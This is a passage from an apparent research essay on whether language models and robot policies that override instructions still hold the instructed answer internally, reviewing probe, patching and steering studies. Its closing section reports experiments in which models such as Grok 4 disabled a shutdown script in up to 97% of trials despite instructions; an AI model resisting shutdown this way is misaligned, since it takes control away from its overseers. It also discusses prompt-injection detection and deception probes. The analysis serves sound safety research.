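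They attribute the errors to late components that suppress the right count. They measure the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward network by about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward network accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points. But these figures come only from wrong answers, where the gap must be positive by the end of the network. Under the logit lens, most answers have almost no probability until the late layers, as with the forbidden words that appeared only from layer 22. The gap would therefore tend to open late even if no component suppressed the right count.

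Qwen answers "1" almost regardless of the word, so its errors may come from a habit. That makes letter counting a better candidate for suppression than the noun test. Testing this would require weakening the preference for "1" and checking whether the model then gives the right count or some other number.

The most careful controls come from experiments with factual questions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models with one to eight billion parameters questions such as where a person was born. They counted a right answer as readable only if, in the middle layers, its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind. This excludes cases where the model had encoded only that the answer should be a city.

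The right answer was readable with the logit lens in 23% to 42% of failures. It was readable with a trained probe in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for an otherwise identical probe trained on randomly chosen answers. So the model does hold the right answer internally in some of the cases where it gives a wrong one. But the methods often picked out different failures, and the answer was readable with all three of the logit lens, a corrected version of the lens and the trained probe in only 10% to 16%. Sorting overrides by whether "heavy" is readable would therefore produce different groups with different methods.

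### Rejected readings leave traces

A model can also keep traces of an interpretation it has given up. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) used garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into one analysis and then force another. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer first seems to be what the man hunted, until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause.

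After each sentence came the start of another, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured how strongly the model preferred to treat the baby as the object of "washed" instead of the start of a new clause. Two features of the first sentence could affect this preference without any abandoned analysis, namely the missing comma and the choice of verb. He therefore used four versions, with and without a comma after the verb, and with "hunted" or "slept", which cannot take an object:

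trace = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

Each term is the average preference, in log-odds, after that version. The trace averaged 0.72 across 22 models, so the abandoned analysis roughly doubled the odds of reading the next noun as an object. The trace was 76% as large as the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was the object.

Activation patching showed that most of the trace came from the activations at "the deer". Ding replaced these with the activations from the version with a comma, where the deer is a subject from the start. Across nine models this left 37% of the trace, and in the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it left no measurable trace. Replacing the activations of the clause that begins with "ran" left the trace intact. A transformer that reads from left to right does not revise what it computed at earlier positions,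 so the activations at "the deer" still encode the first analysis after the model has moved to the second.

Explicit corrections have a similar effect. One prompt reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then starts a sentence confirming the day. In the control, the first sentence says the dinner is on Thursday, so "Thursday" appears just as often. In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were about 2 to 10 times higher with the withdrawn statement than with the control. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they were lower.

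This is a problem for the simplest form of the retained-answer test. "Thursday" scores higher than in a matched control, and the trace affects the output, but the model may not be disposed to give Thursday as the day of the meeting. An override could leave the same evidence. A model might first read the request for "heavy" correctly, then decide that the user must have made a mistake and wants the ordinary proverb, much as Hermes-4 decided that a user who asked for Russian might have meant French. The activations at the instruction would still favour "heavy" over "purple", although the model had settled on the wrong task.

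### Readable information and its use

A retained answer may also have no effect on what the model writes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether a statement is true. The model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

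They then removed sets of features. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal-sized set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A researcher could therefore change a probe's reading for "heavy" without much effect on what the model writes.

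Removing the probe's entire direction still changed 18% of answers, so the direction as a whole did affect the output. In a count of 90 changed answers, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not bring out correct answers held inside the model. These results come from one model and one layer.

Successfully repairing a failure does not reliably show that the model had retained the answer either. Ruscio and Thompson took each factual failure and raised the final support for the right first token to the level typical of the model's successes. This ranked the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, whether or not the answer had been readable, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. When they paired readable and unreadable failures that had missed by a similar margin, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight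 models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. If successful repair were a sign that the model had retained the answer, the readable failures should have recovered more often.

When the models continued from the corrected first token, only 31% to 38% of their full answers were right. This problem doesn't affect the "heavy" example, where the answer is one short word, but it does affect instructions to write in another language or keep to a format.

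When a model reasons before it answers, a probe may detect a word that is about to appear in the reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B considers several candidates in writing. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. A second probe, trained to find the final answer at the same position, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. The model's later answers were all correct, so wrong answers do not explain the second probe's low score.

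In Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. The models, tasks and probes all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. An attempt to steer the first model's final answer changed none of 400 answers, but the test had failed its own check, so the causal question remains open. In a more exploratory test, copying in the activations from just before a mention of another candidate changed the next candidate named accordingly in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%. A probe that finds "heavy" in the middle of a reasoning trace should therefore be paired with a second probe that predicts the next word, or the researcher may mistake a passing mention for a retained answer.

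### A stricter test for "heavy"

To support the suppressed-desire account, a test of whether a model holds a right answer it doesn't give needs a matched control, an intervention that causes the model to give that answer, and a separate measure of how the model understood the task. None of these studies of wrong answers combines all three.

As a control, the researcher can adapt the test that changes the queried noun. They give new last words for two sayings, "heavy" for "Absence makes the heart grow" and "purple" for "Too many cooks spoil the", and then request one of the sayings. The words appear equally often, and their order varies from prompt to prompt. When only the requested saying changes, the probe's reading should change from "heavy" to "purple". This has to hold on the prompts where the model overrides the instruction, not just on average over all prompts. As in the noun test,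 using the same lists with unfamiliar openings would show how often the model loses track of which word goes with which opening.

A causal release weakens the familiar ending, for example by removing the habitual task's vector, without adding anything in favour of "heavy". Steering towards the instructed answer is not a causal release, because it can succeed even when the model has retained nothing. Robotics researchers have also tried this kind of steering with instructed objects.

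Suppose weakening the habit produces "heavy" on 60% of overrides and "purple" on 5%. Later layers might still have read the word from the prompt again instead of using the signal the probe detects. To check this, the researcher can block attention from the answer position to the instruction in the layers after the one where the probe finds "heavy", much as Ding blocked attention to withdrawn statements. The researcher can also erase the signal before weakening the habit. If "heavy" then drops to 8%, the signal was responsible for the model answering "heavy" once the habit was weakened. Erasing the signal should also make "heavy" less likely in runs where the model obeys. If it doesn't, the researcher may have removed features that only the probe uses.

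The model's reading of the task has to be measured during the same override, before the release changes anything. The task probe from the decoding test can measure it. The table assumes that the control and the erasure check have succeeded.

| Task the model appears to have inferred | Does weakening the habit release "heavy"? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new ending, as clearly as when the model obeys | Yes | A suppressed desire |
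| A new ending, as clearly as when the model obeys | No | The model knew the task but did not carry the word through to the answer, or the habit is still too strong |
| The usual ending | Yes | A trace of a reading that the model had rejected, or a release that also changed the inferred task |
| The usual ending | No | A misread task |

A test that doesn't measure which task the model inferred would get the third row wrong, because it would count an interpretation the model rejected as a desire it suppressed. To find out whether weakening the habit changed the inferred task, the researcher can apply the task probe again at a later layer. If the probe's result has moved from the usual ending to a new one, weakening the habit corrected a misreading, even though "heavy" was in the activations all along.

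## Conflicts between two instructions

When two instructions conflict, the prompt states both tasks, so researchers can give each one alone, swap their positions and record which one the model carries out. They have to infer the competing task when it is a habit, such as completing a proverb, because the prompt doesn't state it.

Suppose a developer tells a model to answer only in English and a user then asks for French. The developer's instruction is usually in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's messages. Under the instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text that the model retrieves with its tools. The model should therefore answer in English, and answering in French is an override if training or context favours French.

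Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models 41 conflicts between instructions, such as one to write JSON code and another to write plain prose. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when they were given alone, so inability is unlikely to explain the failures when they conflicted. In those conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 10% of the time and the best model 96%. Llama followed an instruction 29 percentage points less often when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it came first in a user message containing both.

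*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) finds the same reversal in newer open models. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, it put the same policy at the start of the conversation as either a system message or a labelled user message. In all 26 configurations of 14 models, the model followed the policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was a system message. Developers therefore can't assume that a system prompt gives an instruction priority, including an instruction to allow a shutdown.

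### Three things a probe might read

In the conflict between the English and French instructions, a probe could detect which instructions are present, which task the model is carrying out, or which instruction it treats as authoritative. The table shows what each account predicts when the model answers in French.

| What the probe reads | Misidentified-task account | Suppressed-desire account |
|---|---|---|
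| Instructions present | English and French | English and French |
| Task under way before the answer forms | French | English, with French competing |
| Instruction with authority | Usually French | Usually English |

The misidentified-task account is about which task the model took up, so only evidence of which task the model is carrying out tests it directly. The presence of both instructions doesn't test it, because both are present whether or not the model obeys. Evidence of which instruction the model gives more authority is indirect, because a model could rank the English instruction first and never apply that ranking, or be disposed to answer in English without ranking the instructions at all.

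A system prompt is easy to detect in a model's activations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, asked models 100 general questions, with and without 20 system prompts of five kinds. In 14 models, a probe identified the kind of prompt 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. They also measured how much each prompt changed the computation by comparing each layer's activations with those from the run without a system prompt. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95, where 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same structure.

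| Kind of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal | 4.9% |

Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them. But a model that answers a harmless question normally is obeying an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the safety prompts had little to change in the answers to most of the 100 questions. The probe may also have recognised individual prompts rather than types of prompt, because each prompt was paired with every question and could appear in both the training and test data.

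The measure of change is weak evidence of which task a prompt produces. Prompts that restricted the model and a prompt that lifted all restrictions changed the same layers by similar amounts, with an average correlation of 0.997 between their layer profiles. The measure compares each prompt with a no-prompt baseline, so two opposite instructions can get the same score.

### Decoding the task under way

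*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* looks more directly for a signal of which task the model is carrying out. It studies prompt injection, in which someone inserts an instruction into a prompt to replace the original task. Probes trained at each layer could detect whether the model was carrying out the original task or the inserted one. The signal generalised across models, inserted tasks and ways of inserting them, and to two existing sets of tests, so it is unlikely to reflect only the vocabulary of particular tasks. Steering along a single direction also made models keep to the original task more often, without harming their general ability to follow instructions.

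This is evidence that activations distinguish the two tasks, but it does not show how the inserted task overrode the original. Under both accounts, the model carries out the inserted task whenever the inserted instruction succeeds. A probe that reads the task just before the output may therefore only be predicting the output, and could give the same reading whether the model misread its task or the original task was outcompeted by the inserted one.

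Balp-Straffon and colleagues' best probe on Llama-3.1-8B used activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier that used no activations reached 80% when given only which conflict it was, how each instruction was phrased and which one came from the system. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, also found that models favour certain kinds of constraint regardless of priority, so the content of a conflict often predicts which instruction the model follows.

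The other 17 points could come from a decision about the task or from an answer that is already forming. The probe scored best at layer 26 of 32, which is late enough for either. In two other models, probes at the end of the system prompt also predicted well which instruction would win, but they can't have been detecting how the model resolved the conflict, because the user's instruction came later. Probes at other positions in those two models scored close to chance.

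Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used 120,000 prompts with conflicting instructions about language, length or keywords. In some prompts, the system message conflicted with the user's message. In the others, the user's message contained both instructions and attributed them to people or sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. Zeng trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the response would obey the first instruction, the second or neither. The probes' performance rose steeply and levelled off around layer 10, and Zeng concludes that the model encodes its decision early.

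The scores were above 0.89, where random guessing gives 0.5, but high scores are easier to get on this measure when one outcome dominates. It measures how often the probe ranks a correct label above an incorrect one, with all the labels pooled. If the user's instruction wins 80% of the time and the other two outcomes occur 10% of the time each, a probe that ignored the activations and always reported those frequencies would score 0.85. Zeng also has no counterpart to the 80% baseline, so the rise by layer 10 may show only that information about the two instructions has reached the last position.

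A better probe would get its labels from the prompt instead of the response. Suppose the system asks for three sentences and the user asks for ten. The researcher adds a statement that one of the instructions is meant for a later message, and trains the probe to identify the one that applies now. Every training prompt contains both instructions, and both tasks allow the same opening word, so the probe can't identify the right instruction just by detecting which one is present or what the next word will be. Varying the wording of the statement keeps the probe from relying on a single phrase.

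The researcher then applies the probe, layer by layer, to real conflicts in which the model follows the user's instruction. If the probe detects only the ten-sentence task from the first layer where it works, the model probably misread the task. If it first detects the three-sentence task as clearly as it does when the model obeys that instruction, and the ten-sentence task takes over in later layers, the model more likely read the task correctly but failed to act on it, although it could have reinterpreted the request in between. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) finds that task representations formed in early layers select the pathways that later layers use, which is a reason to check the early layers. A linear probe can easily separate these representations, but they affect the output in a non-linear way, so a researcher who can read the task from them may not be able to change it.

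### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

Zeng also measured how much each instruction's text contributed, through attention, to the logit of the model's first word. Zeng counted a conflict as detected if one instruction raised the logit and the other lowered it. This happened in 25.6% of conflicts between system and user, and in 16.4% of conflicts between a majority and a minority view. The system's instruction raised the logit in only 10.9% of the detected system-user conflicts, while the majority's raised it in 71.7% of the detected majority-minority conflicts.

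Detecting a conflict in this sense doesn't ensure that the model follows the right instruction, but the measure is only weak evidence that the model noticed a conflict. An instruction to use English could lower the logit of a French word even if the model had never compared the two instructions. The chosen word also depends on which instruction the model followed, so that instruction will usually have contributed more to it.

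Zeng's formula divides each contribution by the sum of the two, so a negative sum reverses which instruction appears to favour a word more. If the system's text adds 1 to the word's logit and the user's text subtracts 3, the sum is −2, which makes the system's share −0.5 and the user's 1.5. The user's instruction then appears to favour a word that it opposed.

Asking the model is a more direct check. In Kariyappa and Suh's test with English and French, Gemma-4-31B stopped following the higher-priority instruction as the conversation grew longer. Yet when asked, it almost always identified that the request conflicted with that instruction and that its French answer had broken it. But the question itself may have prompted the model to identify the conflict. As in Yang's akrasia test, the evidence that the model could do so comes from a different prompt from the one on which it failed.

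In a similar set of conflicts, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, 2026) added a sentence to the system prompt stressing that the model must always follow the constraint. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose only from 6.6% to 10.8%, and the attention heads that favoured the user's text stayed nearly the same. The researchers then changed how much information those heads carried from each message.

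| Change to the selected heads | Compliance with the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Strengthen the system prompt only | 42.5% |
| Also weaken the user's message by a quarter | 60.6% |
| Also weaken the user's message by three quarters | 82.9% |

Strengthening the system prompt's instruction changed many answers, so the model must have had that instruction available. But the default boost is 3.5 times the normal strength, enough to overcome either a misreading or a competing task. Weakening the user's message helped further, which shows that it was competing with the system prompt. Unlike a habit, however, the user's message is also evidence of what the user wants, so weakening it could correct the model's reading of the task as well as reduce the competition.

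This method's success also doesn't show whether the model represents authority, because the researchers choose which text to strengthen. Geng and colleagues found that claims of seniority, expertise or majority support influenced models more than system and user roles did. In Zeng's probes, the directions that predicted obedience were similar across the three kinds of social conflict but nearly at right angles to the direction for system-user conflicts. A single, general representation of authority would probably produce more similar directions. However, each social conflict fell within one message, while the system-user conflicts spanned two, so the layout may explain some of the difference.

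Probes for the role a model assigns to a piece of text would be closer to a test of authority. The forum post *steering role confusion* discusses such probes and reports that steering tests produced no significant change in behaviour, so it is unclear whether the model uses what the probes detect.

### The compliance direction

Heo and colleagues used instructions that did not conflict to look for a direction in the activations that marks compliance in general. The direction generalized to new tasks but not to new kinds of instruction, and steering along it improved compliance. It was more closely related to how prompts were phrased than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. As with the differently worded Stroop prompts, an effect of phrasing is consistent with both misreading the task and failing to act on it.

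Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results suggest a similar limit on transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes that predicted which instruction would win averaged 68% within a category of constraint, such as formatting or tone, and 50% across categories, which is no better than chance. In gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 65% and 56%.

They also tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards the system prompt on four conflicts. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Averaging the directions from four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53.0%. Each conflict came in two versions, with the instructions swapped between system and user, and compliance hardly improved in two of the eight versions. Some successes were also scoring errors, because the test for present tense checked only that an answer had no past-tense verbs, so answers in the future tense passed.

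When two instructions conflict, obeying one usually means breaking the other, so making a model more compliant in general may not make it follow the right one. Zeng built a steering vector from the difference between majority-minority prompts and system-user prompts, hoping to strengthen obedience to the system. In one example, the system told the model to use the word "like" at least ten times and the user told it to use the word fewer than two times. The steered model used it 20 times. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, the steered model used it 339 times, breaking the system's instruction. The vector seems to have strengthened the instruction to repeat the word, whether it came from the system or the user, although these are single examples and strong steering had also made the text nearly incoherent.

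## Robot policies that reach for the usual object

A robot's surroundings can lead it to override an instruction even when no other instruction conflicts with it. Suppose the robot picked up the tomato sauce in every training demonstration at a table with several bottles. It could then succeed by recognizing the scene, without using the instruction. If someone later asks for the barbecue sauce, it may still pick up the tomato sauce.

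In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies, the programs that turn a robot's inputs into movements. Some were vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. The others were world action models, which also learn to predict video of what will happen next. In simulated scenes, Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction to name another object within reach. The policies still went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the instructed one in 0.5% to 13.0%.

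The same policies can use language when the task requires it. In a set of tasks that share one scene but have different goals, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut success from at least 97% to 12% or less. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) likewise finds that language affects what such models do only when the scene alone does not determine the task.

Inability could still explain some of these errors. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built LIBERO-CF, a test that gives policies new but feasible instructions in familiar simulated scenes. When they removed the usual object, average success with the instructed one rose from 20.0% to 40.0% across three models, so some of the failures were overrides. But one model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded only 14.4% of the time, so inability probably explains many of its errors. Removing the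 object is as ambiguous a test as blocking the word "fonder", because the policy may have turned to the instructed object only when the usual task became impossible.

### Isolating the instruction's effect

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two objects compete inside world action models. Its main experiments give OpenWAM, an open model, the same image with two different instructions. B is the usual object and A is the other one. Ji and colleagues assume that the activations at each object's place in the image are a sum of up to three parts: the object's appearance (v), a prior signal (P) if training favoured that object, and an instruction signal (I) if the instruction names it.

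| Instruction | Activations at A | Activations at B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| Pick up B | v_A | v_B + P + I |

For each instruction, they subtract the activations at B from those at A:

D_A = (v_A + I) − (v_B + P)

D_B = v_A − (v_B + P + I)

Appearance and the prior signal are the same in both differences, so subtracting one difference from the other removes them, while averaging the two removes the instruction signal:

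I = (D_A − D_B) / 2

U = (D_A + D_B) / 2 = (v_A − v_B) − P

The prior signal can't be isolated in this way because it is always added to B, along with B's appearance. For example, suppose the vectors are single numbers. If v_A is 5, v_B is 3, P is 4 and I is 1, then D_A is −1 and D_B is −3, which gives an I of 1 and a U of −2. The results are the same if v_A is 1 and P is 0, with v_B and I unchanged.

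The value of I also depends on the assumption that the instruction marks A as strongly as it marks B. If the two strengths differ, the formula returns their average. A model that marked B when told to pick up B, but marked nothing when told to pick up A, would still have an I equal to half the strength of B's mark. The subtraction therefore can't show that the instructed object was marked during an override, which matters for the two accounts. A third run, with an instruction that names neither object, would give each mark's strength separately.

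### Two ways to redirect the robot

Ji and colleagues then edited OpenWAM's activations, without retraining the model, in 132 scenes that each had two candidate objects. In one edit, they added 32 times I to the activations at the instructed object. In the other, they moved the prior-associated component from the usual object to the instructed one. For this, they used the direction of U averaged over scenes because they could not separate P from it.

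| Version of OpenWAM | Instructed tasks completed, of 132 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5 | 3.8% |
| Instruction signal amplified | 70 | 53.0% |
| Prior-associated component moved | 67 | 50.8% |

The gripper reached the instructed object in 7.0% of scenes before the edits, 80.0% with the first edit and 84.0% with the second. It reached the object more often than the robot completed the task. Each figure comes from one attempt per scene.

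Ji and colleagues conclude that OpenWAM represents the instructed target correctly, but too weakly to overcome the prior. The success of amplification supports this, because I comes from the model's own response to the instruction and points in a similar direction across scenes. If the instruction had no effect at the objects, there would have been nothing consistent to amplify.

But the edit was much stronger than normal: by the average lengths that Ji and colleagues report, 32 times I is nearly three times as long as U, the whole component it had to overcome. As with function-vector repair, an edit that large could work either by correcting a wrong choice of target or by overpowering a habit. The researchers also used the simulator's exact object outlines to place the signal on the right object, so the model did not have to find that object.

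Fang and colleagues amplified the instruction without pointing to an object. They ran the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference between the two predicted movements, much as Douglas and colleagues did with logits. This raised the success rate of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the prediction without an instruction. These gains are much smaller, perhaps partly because the method didn't use outlines. But the models also differ, and Fang and colleagues changed the final movements instead of the activations.

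Moving the prior-associated component from B to A is weaker evidence that the instruction was outweighed, because the robot could then have picked up A even if the instruction signal contributed nothing. If the component marks the object the model has selected, the model had selected the wrong target and the edit corrected the selection. If it carries a habit of grasping a certain object, the edit redirected that habit to A, and the robot may have followed it again. The edit may also have made A resemble the usual object, because U includes differences in appearance. A better test would remove the component from B and add nothing to A. If the robot then picked up A, something already in the model must have favoured it.

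### Had the model selected the right object?

Ji and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from the activations at an object, whether the instruction named that object or another candidate. A probe whose output did not depend on the instruction would score exactly 50%. They compared a version of OpenWAM that rarely followed new instructions with one they had trained on demonstrations of different tasks in identical scenes. Across 270 combinations of layer and component, probe accuracy averaged 51.5% in the first model and 77.5% in the second. No probe reached 90% in the first model, while 91 did in the second.

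Taken alone, the 51.5% suggests that the first model had hardly identified the instructed object. Jiang and colleagues could decode the instructed target almost perfectly from other policies that ignored it, but their probes used the activations at the instruction's own words. "Barbecue sauce" is easy to detect there whether or not the model has connected the words with a bottle. In one published example, the words for the barbecue sauce attended mainly to the tomato sauce. A policy can therefore encode the instruction and still select the wrong object, which means it has misidentified which object the task involves.

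A probe near chance does not rule out a weak signal, though. The paired subtraction cancels the objects' appearance, while a probe reads a single run, where differences in appearance are much larger than the instruction's effect. But the model's later layers also receive only a single run, so a signal that is hard for a probe to find may be hard for them to use. The two results also come from versions of OpenWAM trained on different sets of tasks, so the 51.5% was not measured on the model that Ji and colleagues edited.

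Their training method, linear-decodability supervision, makes the instructed object easier to read from the model's activations. During training, simple classifiers at three layers predict which object the instruction names, and their errors are used to update both the classifiers and the model. The new instructions have labels for the right object but no demonstrations of the movements. The classifiers are discarded after training. On all of LIBERO-CF, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and in scenes left out of the new labels it reached 49.6%. Success on the original tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%.

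This result supports misidentification more strongly than the edits do. The added training taught the model which object was meant, and its existing skills were enough for the rest. If the model had already been selecting the right object, more training to select it should have helped little, unless that training also strengthened the signal.

Ji and colleagues have evidence that the lessons did strengthen it. In scenes without the new labels, the average I at one layer became about four times as long and kept much the same direction. They also estimated which direction in the activations influences the movement. Before training, U averaged −9.5 along that direction and I averaged 2.8, where positive values favour A. The total was therefore −6.7 when the instruction was to pick up A and −12.3 when it was to pick up B. The instruction shifted the total towards the requested object, but both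 totals favoured B, the usual object. After training, the totals were 7.3 and −18.3, so each favoured the requested object.

These totals are consistent with the instruction losing to a competing influence. They could reflect how strongly each influence acted on the gripper, or the model's estimate of which object is the target. Bigelow and colleagues' equation had the same ambiguity because it combined evidence and steering into a single balance. OpenWAM's failures are best described as a weak instruction signal losing to something learned from the scene, which doesn't clearly favor either a misreading of the task or a failure to act on it.

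### From robots to text

These numbers probably do not apply to text models. A text model has been trained to follow many kinds of instructions, whereas a robot policy may have seen only one task in a given scene and never learned that the instruction determines which object to reach for. OpenWAM also feeds the instruction into the image activations through separate attention layers, while most text models process the instruction and the material it applies to as one sequence.

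Robot policies also differ in how they use instructions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched activations in two policies. In GR00T N1.7, the instruction's influence on movement was concentrated in early layers that attend to the encoded text and images. In π0.5, it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on the same data relied on irrelevant visual cues to very different degrees. The cue affected the movement signal in early layers, and the instruction later corrected that signal in some models but barely or not at all in others.

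The paired design is easier to transfer than the results. For the proverb, a researcher would use the same opening twice, asking for "heavy" once and "fonder" once. Suppose the logit of "heavy" minus that of "fonder" is −2 with the first instruction and −14 with the second. The instruction's effect is half the difference between these margins, or 6. Their average, −8, combines the proverb habit with any general preference for "fonder" as a word, just as U combines P with appearance.

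Gerigk and colleagues' design can separate that mixture. In their training data, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint, which was irrelevant to the movement required. They then tested each instruction with each viewpoint and measured their effects separately. The equivalent for text is to repeat both requests with an unfamiliar opening. If the average margin with that opening is −1, the general preference accounts for 1 of the 8 and the proverb for the other 7.

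### Does a clarification work through its content?

Of the four tests, clarifying the prompt is the easiest to run on a text model, but an added sentence can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Park, Kim and colleagues designed controls for this while studying corrections given to robots (*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, 2026). They collected 684 failed attempts by five public vision-language-action models. Another model watched each failure and wrote a correction, such as "move the gripper further right before closing it". The robot then tried again from the same starting position with the correction added to its instruction.

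Park and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. The first was a plain retry with a new random seed, the number that sets the random part of the policy's behaviour. The second was a reversed correction, for example saying left instead of right. The third was a neutral sentence of about the same length, which began "Please follow the task instruction as written" and gave no advice about movement. They also retrained the five kinds of model on instructions that describe each stage of a movement, and repeated the comparison on 963 new failures.

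| Second attempt | Success, public models | Success, retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 20.9% | 14.4% |
| Correction | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| Reversed correction | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Neutral sentence | 19.7% | 11.8% |

In the public models, corrections halved the success rate compared with a plain retry. The neutral sentence did not, so added length alone does not explain the drop. Correct advice also did little better than the opposite advice, which suggests that the words disturbed the policies without guiding them. The neutral sentence even helped one model, InternVLA-M1, which succeeded 35.7% of the time with it and 26.1% on a plain retry. Without this control, a similar gain from a real clarification could be mistaken for evidence that it had corrected a misreading.

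Success rates can also miss a real effect of a correction's content. Park and colleagues compared the robot's path under each correction with its path under the reversed version. In the public models, the paths differed in the advised direction in 53.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the retrained models, they did so in 84.4% of cases, although corrections still did not succeed more often than plain retries overall. The retrained models had learned to move as advised, but this often did not complete the task.

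These failures are in how the robot carries out a task, so they are not instruction overrides, but the same controls would work for the proverb. The reversal of "This exercise collects new endings for old sayings" would be "This exercise collects the usual endings of old sayings". Park and colleagues' neutral sentence also tells the robot to make sure it succeeds. A text version would therefore control for insistence, just as an irrelevant sentence controls for added length. If the model samples its words at random, the experiment also needs a plain retry, because some prompts chosen for their overrides will produce "heavy" the second time anyway.

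If the model writes "heavy" on 20% of plain retries, and the clarification raises this to 60% while the insistent and irrelevant sentences leave it near 20%, the clarification's content probably caused the increase. If all three sentences raise it to about 60%, the increase isn't evidence of a misreading. The reversed sentence is most informative when the clarification fails to stop the override. If the clarification raises the margin for "heavy" and the reversal lowers it, but the model still writes "fonder", the clarification's meaning affected the output, but not enough to change the answer.

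## Shutdown instructions during a task

One dispute over shutdown experiments is about what a clarifying sentence does. Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, had models work through simple maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models saw a notice that running the command again would shut down the machine. A model could run the command and leave the problems unfinished, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. In most versions of the experiment, the researchers had told the model beforehand to allow the shutdown.

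*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The rate was as high as 97%, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Finishing the problems corresponds to "fonder" here, since models learn in training to complete tasks. If the misidentified-task account is right, the model thinks its main task is to finish the problems and the shutdown is an obstacle. If the suppressed-desire account is right, the model knows it should let the machine shut down, but a stronger tendency to finish the problems determines what it does.

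### From a request to an order

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical assessment of the evidence, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. The models were not overriding an instruction in these trials, because nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. A plain instruction in the user's message reduced the rate to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The table gives Grok 4's rate under each wording. Its first and last rows come from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* and the others from Thorstad.

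| Instruction | Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |
| Allow it (in the system prompt) | 97% |

Grok 4's resistance fell only five points, to 67%, under wording that specifies what to do if the shutdown comes before the model has finished. If Grok 4 had only been unsure about that, the rate should have fallen much further. In log-odds, this clarification lowered resistance by about 0.2, and the strongest wording lowered it by another 4.6.

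The strongest wording gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, but it also began with "IMPORTANT" and used "YOU MUST" in capitals. Grok 4 may therefore have understood the earlier, polite request to allow a shutdown and needed more forceful wording to act on it. Or it may have taken the whole set-up for a puzzle and the request for part of it, though the explicit priority makes that reading less plausible.

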